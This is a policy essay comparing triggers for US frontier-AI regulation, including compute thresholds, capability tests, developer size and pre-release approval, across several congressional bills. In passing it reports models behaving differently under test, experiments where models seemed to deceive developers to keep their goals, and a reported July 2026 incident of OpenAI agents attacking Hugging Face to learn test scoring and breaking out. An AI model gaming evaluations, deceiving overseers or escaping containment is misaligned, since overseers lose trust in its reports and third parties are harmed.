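A compute threshold can trigger a duty to protect a model's weights before the weights exist. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need roughly three months to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company has to plan a training run that large, so it knows in advance that it will cross the threshold, and officials can find a building that holds 30,000 chips.

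The main objection is that training computation is a weak proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of that threshold mostly wanted a rough way to pick out the next generation of models. Since late 2024, developers have also sold models that work through a problem before answering, and these usually do better when they run longer. Running such a model on more chips can therefore make it more capable without adding to its training computation.

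Counting the operations is also difficult. Suppose a company uses 9×10^25 operations for training and another 2×10^25 to run an older model that writes practice problems for the new one. The total exceeds the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only training and modification, so the company could argue that its model is not covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether failed training runs count. They expect companies to keep models just below the threshold and regulators to respond with audits that do little for safety.

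In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. They need a way to raise it because a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary companies as chips got cheaper. But if training methods also became twice as efficient every year, then in three years a model trained with an eighth of the threshold would be as capable as one trained at the threshold today, and officials would have no power to bring it under the act.

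A compute threshold can still be useful even if it is inaccurate, as long as crossing it leads to tests rather than a ban. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to run some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous small model is a more serious error, so the law needs another way to find such models.

An extra condition can make a trigger apply too late. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), also used 10^26 operations, but it covered a model only if users in the United States could reach it and it was either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, nuclear development or hacking. The first of those conditions would have covered a Chinese model that Americans could use, but not an American model that its developer kept in-house, even though somebody could steal it.

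### Measured capability

Regulators could instead test for the dangerous ability itself. For example, a rule might apply to any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. This trigger fits the danger best because it would cover any model with that ability, whatever its size, and exclude large models that lack it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are doubtful about relying on dangerous capabilities as a trigger for now. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to recognise them, and much of the value of early regulation is in finding out. If the law applied only to models with a proven dangerous ability, officials would have no power to look for it beforehand. Lawmakers can avoid this problem if they base the duty to test on a different trigger, such as compute, and then use the results to decide what the developer must do next.

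Tests can also miss abilities. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server, but succeeds only once in every 100 attempts on average. If testers try 100 times, they have a 37% chance of seeing no success. If they try 300 times, the chance is still about 5%. A criminal gang that tries 10,000 times can expect about 100 successes. The gang may also have better tools than the testers, or more time to retrain the model.

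A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, though researchers dispute whether models would do this in ordinary use. A more practical warning came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how a test was scored. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing test behaviour with records of ordinary work, but few such records exist for an unreleased model.

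A developer that wants to avoid regulation can also test its model badly, by making few attempts or giving it poor tools. The bills therefore involve outside evaluators. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations.

Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach because private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government and can update their methods without waiting for Congress. The weakness is that a private verifier usually wants its customers to come back. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to address this by requiring verifiers to hold a licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models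 it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*).

Government evaluators have less reason to please a laboratory, but the federal testing centre would struggle to place staff inside every leading company on its small budget.

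Testers also need to know what counts as a pass. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the July text, the test was whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, an expected cost of $2 billion, could pass if it were likely to bring $30 billion in benefits. A very useful model could thus be allowed to carry a lot of risk, and the people who bear the risk might not be the ones who benefit.

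### The developer as the regulated entity

Ball and Ramakrishnan's developer trigger could depend on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on computing power. A company above the threshold would have duties covering everything it does, whichever models it is training.

A developer trigger has a clear advantage for dangers that do not belong to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two examples of risks that rules about model properties overlook. A spy could steal a company's best training method by copying its engineers' notes, without touching a model, and an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor internal agents. A developer trigger would also have covered o1-mini, the small but capable model that SB 1047 would have missed.

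The July FRONTIER Act considers a developer's size only after applying the compute threshold. The developer and its affiliated companies, counted together, must have met both financial tests in any one row of this table over the previous three years.

| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
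| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed verifier assess its framework and safeguards |

The framework must explain how the company protects unpublished weights and decides whether to use a model internally. The bill also treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, whereas under California's law a theft that injures nobody usually goes unreported.

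But the bill loses some of the benefits of a developer trigger by combining the tests. The framework applies only to the company's frontier models (those above 10^26 operations), so a giant company's small, dangerous model would not be covered. The revenue test also leaves out a laboratory that sells nothing. A startup that raised $5 billion, spent $4 billion on a secret model and earned no revenue would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, although its whole business takes place before release.

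Some ways of gaming a spending test are easy to block. Counting affiliates' spending stops a company from avoiding the test by splitting itself up, and the bill counts development spending however a company's accountants classify it. A three-year window makes it difficult to avoid the rule by cutting spending for a few months.

The deeper objection is that spending is also only a proxy for risk. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on driving software and pose no catastrophic risk, while a small laboratory could cheaply train a dangerous model on a better model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models and uses should still play some part in regulation. They think frontier companies matter most at present, which is reasonable because a small laboratory can generally copy a model only after one of those companies has built it.

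### Approval before release or internal use

Under an approval rule, a developer applies and must wait while its model is examined and the government decides whether to approve it. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use as well as before release, hold models to government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

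The leading companies have their own proposals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. The draft would cover only foreseeable and imminent risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

| Proposal | What sets off the main duty | Who tests | When the government could stop a model |
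|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Deployment inside or outside the company | Government evaluators | If a release seems unacceptably dangerous, or by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | By refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Licensed private verifiers | If it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
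| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation of a laboratory and its frontier models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | If it threatens over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

An approval requirement is the best trigger for open-weight models, because officials can act before the developer publishes the weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply its ban on deployment to open-source releases, with a minimum penalty of $1 million a day.

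A rule on release does not address theft or in-house accidents. The SAFE AI Act goes further, but testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and OpenAI's agents broke out during this kind of work. If evaluators had tested the same prototype on the same badly isolated computers, the result might have been similar. An approval rule therefore also needs a standard for isolating a model before the first test.

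Emergency powers could catch some of what end-use rules miss. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend a model, including its internal use, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains. The SAFE AI Act would create a similar power for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But a stolen model may sit unused on a foreign server for a year, so it may be hard to show that a weakly guarded model poses an immediate danger.

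Unlike the other bills, the SAFE AI Act would also let the federal testing centre limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Limits on capability growth would run into the same measurement problems as capability tests, so limits on inputs such as chips would be easier to enforce.

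The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI. Liability applies after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. However, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, victims have to seek compensation, which can be slow and expensive.

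Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. A company that releases a major model every six months would release three in that time.

### Would licensing protect incumbents or invite abuse?

Critics say licensing helps big companies because they can best afford it. Suppose an evaluation costs $20 million. That is 0.2% of the $10 billion in spending that makes a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, but a fifth of the budget of a startup that has raised $100 million. The objection is therefore strong if every developer needs a licence but weak if only the largest do. As with SB 1047, startups could still suffer if larger companies stopped publishing open weights.

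Established companies may also shape the rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic told Politico that the proposals are sensible and that it has advocated them openly since June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in narrow blocking powers, since the June export order cut off two of its models. But officials may still need a clear standard, even if Anthropic has a selfish reason to want one.

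The objection about arbitrary power is harder to dismiss. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as formalising government approval for releases. No statute set the test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way.

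Developers already need something close to a licence, which weakens the usual case against licensing. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A statute could add published criteria, deadlines and judicial review. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. A hostile administration could still abuse a written test, but it would have to explain its decisions.

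Anthropic's stricter standard would protect companies from an official who acts on a hunch, but proving an imminent risk of 50 deaths before a release may be impossible. A vague standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" lets officials act on weaker evidence but also makes it easier for them to punish a company they dislike. A sensible compromise would let officials delay a release briefly on reasonable suspicion and require much stronger evidence for a long ban.

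In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress has a chance to pass a lighter law that still deals with the core concerns. Members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" regulation, but any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that favours a light touch. That is a good reason to expect a compromise, but it doesn't show that the compromise would be enough. For example, publishing a framework would not have stopped the July break-in, since OpenAI already had one.

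### Foreign developers and international inspection

No American rule, whatever its trigger, stops a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which on paper may include a Beijing company with American customers. Officials could forbid American cloud companies to host the company's model, but they could not inspect its data centre or stop it from publishing the weights.

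*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a system in which each country would regulate its own developers, an international agency would check how well it did so, and countries without an approved system could not import advanced chips. Chips are physical and few companies can make them, so the threat of losing them gives governments a reason to let inspectors in.

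Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gate of a missile plant in Utah for 13 years, while Americans did the same at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia. Watching the gate works for missiles because they are too big to smuggle out, but a model can leave as a file. Laboratories would also worry that inspections could make theft more likely, since some inspectors might be spies.

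China would also have to want the deal. It already makes some of its own chips and gets others through smugglers, so the threat of an import ban may not be enough. Fear of the other side's models might persuade both governments, as fear of missiles persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987. Even with a deal, inspectors who looked for large training runs would miss a laboratory that copied a model without one.

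### Which combination leaves the fewest gaps?

In this table, "yes" means the trigger applies to someone while they can still prevent the harm, provided the law attaches the right duty.

| Early danger | End use | Compute | Measured capability | Developer | Approval before release | Approval before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No | Large models only | Only after testing | Big companies only | No | Only after testing |
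| Theft of training methods | No | No | No | Big companies only | No | No |
| Accident during internal testing | No | Large models only | Only after testing | Big companies only | No | Only if the tests are safe |
| Copying through a model's answers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Publication of dangerous weights | No | Large models only | Yes, if tests find the danger | Big companies only | Yes | No |
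| A foreign rival's own model | No | No | No | No | No | No |

End-use rules do worst on these dangers, although they still work for hiring and lending. The developer trigger covers the most rows of the table, but it can miss small companies. A compute threshold catches a small company that starts a large training run, and a capability test can show that a model trained with less compute is dangerous.

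How a law joins its triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. The FRONTIER Act joins them with "and", so the heavier duties apply only to companies that cross the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. Each added condition leaves out more companies, such as the startup with $4 billion in spending and no revenue. With "or", either a large training run or very high spending on AI would be enough, and the startup would be covered. The carmaker would be covered too, but a quick check of its models could release it from most duties.

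The combination with the fewest gaps would start with that "or" test and require developers to protect weights and training methods and to isolate models during testing. Capability tests would then determine which models need approval before their developers rely on them internally or publish their weights. Ordinary end-use rules would still cover customers' use. Copying would remain a partial gap because copiers lie about who they are, so developers would have to keep monitoring customer accounts.

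The foreign rival would still be the largest gap. Chip controls can delay its next model, and an inspection agreement might one day cover its large training runs. Until then, hospitals and power companies need to fix their software on the assumption that someone abroad will have a model that can attack it.
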